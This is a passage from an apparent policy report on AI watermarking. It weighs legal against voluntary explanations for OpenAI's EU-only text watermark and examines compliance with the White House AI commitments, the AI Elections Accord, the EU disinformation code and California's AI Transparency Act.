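| The legal duty | The timing, the EU-only default and OpenAI's own wording | Why API customers outside the EU can also switch the watermark on |
| Better technology | textGrain appears to be newer than the method OpenAI held back | Why most text outside the EU stays unmarked |
| Pressure from rivals | Google and Anthropic had already introduced text watermarks | Why OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic in marking text worldwide |
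| A cautious trial | OpenAI says a regional launch gives it room to learn | Why the trial region is the EU |

The geographical limit is the strongest evidence for the legal explanation. A better watermark works as well in the United States as in the EU, and a company that only wanted a trial could have chosen any country, or a random share of its users, as Google did with Gemini.

OpenAI should also have been less afraid of losing users than in 2023, because two large competitors now had text watermarks. It still left text outside the EU unmarked. It may have seen an advantage in being the unmarked alternative, or it may distrust the technology. The evidence available outside the company is consistent with both explanations.

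OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its images worldwide in early 2024, when no legal duty required it. By May 2024 it had also built an audio watermark into Voice Engine, a voice model then in limited preview. The SynthID watermarks it later added to images and audio are weaker evidence of voluntary action, because they came within three months of the duty. OpenAI therefore acted voluntarily on images and some audio, where it saw a high risk, but waited for the law on text, where marking might drive users away.

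This evidence still comes from one company, with no control group, and OpenAI might have released a text watermark eventually anyway. According to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), OpenAI has not said whether it will make textGrain the default worldwide. If it does so without a new law, that would be some evidence for the voluntary explanation.

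### What the White House commitments covered

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The fifth commitment in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) is to develop provenance systems, watermarks or both for AI-generated audio and visual content, along with tools to check whether a company's own system made a particular item.

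The commitment has some large gaps. It leaves out text and applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermark, so a company that never finishes a watermark never has to mark anything. The July version also covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. Two months later, the September version changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best.

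The White House called the voluntary commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues.

Wang and colleagues examined how well 16 companies kept these promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, four of which concerned marking, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with the other authors.

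The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Marking had the highest average of the eight commitments, 92%, which looks like a success for voluntary action until one separates the companies:

| Companies | Score on the marking commitment |
|---|---|
| Eight companies without audio or image models, including Anthropic and Cohere | 100% |
| Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | 100% |
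| Stability AI | 75% |
| Apple | 0% |

Half of the companies received a full score on the White House marking commitment because they had no models it applied to. The other half averaged about 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. All six companies that had such models and received a full score sat on the C2PA steering committee. This suggests they already cared about marking, so it's hard to know how much the White House commitment added.

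A full score also doesn't show that the marks worked. The researchers gave credit for public documentation and did not test products. Indicator's 2026 audit later found that most companies' public detectors missed some of their own images. OpenAI's full score covers a period when it was holding back its text watermark, which didn't violate the commitment because the commitment didn't mention text.

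Companies did much worse on protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model). They averaged 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Some may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but when outsiders can't check a commitment, they can't tell these companies from ones that have done nothing.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments better suited the first group's existing business practices. They recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did, especially what they changed because of the commitment. They also caution that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory AI rules work better, so their scores alone can't settle the question.

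### Who answers when nobody has to

The AI Elections Accord of February 2024 is a second test of voluntary commitments, with many of the same companies. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reports that signatories promised "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections. The accord's eight commitments include watermarks, metadata and public transparency about company policies.

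The Brennan Center counted how many of the accord's 27 signatories reported on their progress at each of three opportunities. About 85% replied to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website, and 12 replied to the Brennan Center. The companies that reported addressed about two thirds of the commitments on average. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responded all three times.

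The response rates suggest that companies answer more readily when the person asking has some power over them, though the senator also asked first, which may explain some of the difference. The replies are weak evidence of compliance. The Brennan Center accepted every claim without checking it and still found many too vague to count as full compliance. X, for example, told the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" but described no specific mechanism.

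A voluntary scheme could fix some of these weaknesses. The Brennan Center proposes that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, with outside experts in charge, which would allow checks without a statute. But the scheme would not constrain a company that refuses to sign or leaves when the auditors find something, and a large platform has already left a voluntary EU code.

### A voluntary code that became part of a law

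Platforms signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. They promised, among other things, to keep advertising away from disinformation, label false information and give researchers data. *But did they really?*, a study of the reports they filed in early 2023, found them only partly compliant. Some figures were missing or incomplete, and some claims were doubtful or had already proved wrong.

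Twitter, now X, left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023 and was still absent when 42 signatories backed a stronger version in early 2025, according to Digital Journal's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation*. Leaving ended its commitments under the code but not its duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation, could still sue X under that law over access to public data ahead of the German election of February 2025. In May, about three months after the election, a court ruled that it had jurisdiction and interpreted the data-access duty in detail.

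Meanwhile the code was becoming part of the law. The Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed it on 13 February 2025, and since 1 July it has been an official code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* says that, as a result, independent auditors now check signatories' adherence every year, and the code serves as a benchmark for whether very large platforms meet their legal duty to reduce systemic risks.

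Several signatories scaled back their commitments before this took effect. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* calculates that platforms cut their commitments by 31% in early 2025. Microsoft withdrew from all the fact-checking measures, and every platform dropped one of the commitments on researchers' access to data.

The platforms may have pulled back for reasons other than the legal status. At the time, a new US administration was attacking the EU's content rules, and Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact checking commitments* mentions a planned move to user-written "community notes", similar to X's. It's also unclear how much the public lost. According to *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by the European fact-checkers' network EFCSN, some platforms were formally abandoning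 commitments that they had ignored for years.

There is little evidence on whether legal status has improved platforms' behaviour. EFCSN criticises platforms for incomplete compliance "despite" the code's new status, but the reports it analysed cover the second half of 2024, before that status existed. Euronews reported in June 2025, also before the change, that an EU observatory had found a "clear gap" between commitments and verifiable evidence. *Accountability in name only*, based on a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that they remain on the margins and have little insight into how their work affects platforms' decisions. This suggests that platforms comply formally, by filing reports, while little changes for the fact-checkers they claim to work with.

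Unlike the disinformation code, the transparency code doesn't let companies drop individual commitments, so a provider that dislikes watermarking text would have to leave the whole provider section. This makes it harder to withdraw gradually, but it may also have kept some companies from signing. The transparency code also lacks the disinformation code's compulsory annual audit. Its signatories test themselves, and outside checks depend on authorities that are still building up their staff.

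### California's law covers less

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Like the EU rules, it requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, and a free detector. But the Act, as enacted in 2024, doesn't cover text, so it can't explain Claude's text watermark, although Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, calls it "very similar" to the EU rules and suggests that the watermark may also serve to comply with it. The Act applies only to providers with more than a million monthly users. Its penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million.

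OpenAI's marking of AI-generated content matches the difference between the EU and California laws. Both laws cover images and audio, which OpenAI marks everywhere. Only the EU law covers text, which OpenAI marks by default only in the EU. This doesn't prove that the laws caused OpenAI's choices, because it was adding credentials to images months before California passed its law, and a company may find it easier to mark images everywhere than to sort them by region.

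### What legal duties do badly

A company can satisfy a rule without serving its purpose, as the vague training-data summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic show. On marking, The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) describes the rule and the companies' compliance as "pulling in opposite directions". This is partly because Anthropic chooses to mark more than it has to. But Article 50 also lets a provider add a mark that hardly any reader can check, and its requirements would have been different if the law measured success by what readers learn.

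A deadline can also favour whatever technique is already available. In 2024 OpenAI wanted more time to study alternatives for text. Two years later it had to introduce a technique, and the code requires a watermark for long chatbot answers. The code allows other techniques too, but once newsrooms and platforms have built their software around today's watermarks, the cost of replacing that software will make a better method harder to adopt.

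Legislators also depend on the companies' knowledge. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* traces the idea of requiring text watermarks from an opinion of France's digital ethics committee, through G7 discussions in Japan, to the AI Act. But the methods came largely from companies, and Article 50 demands only what is technically feasible. If Google had kept SynthID-Text to itself, Anthropic could have argued more easily in 2026 that no proven method existed for a product of Claude's size.

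Because the legal duty refers to the state of the art, a company that publishes a more robust watermark raises the level that an authority can expect of it and of every other developer. This gives developers a reason not to publish. The leading developers have published their methods anyway, perhaps because they want them to become the standard. If they stopped, the duty would remain in force, but the state of the art would improve more slowly unless universities or public laboratories took over the work.
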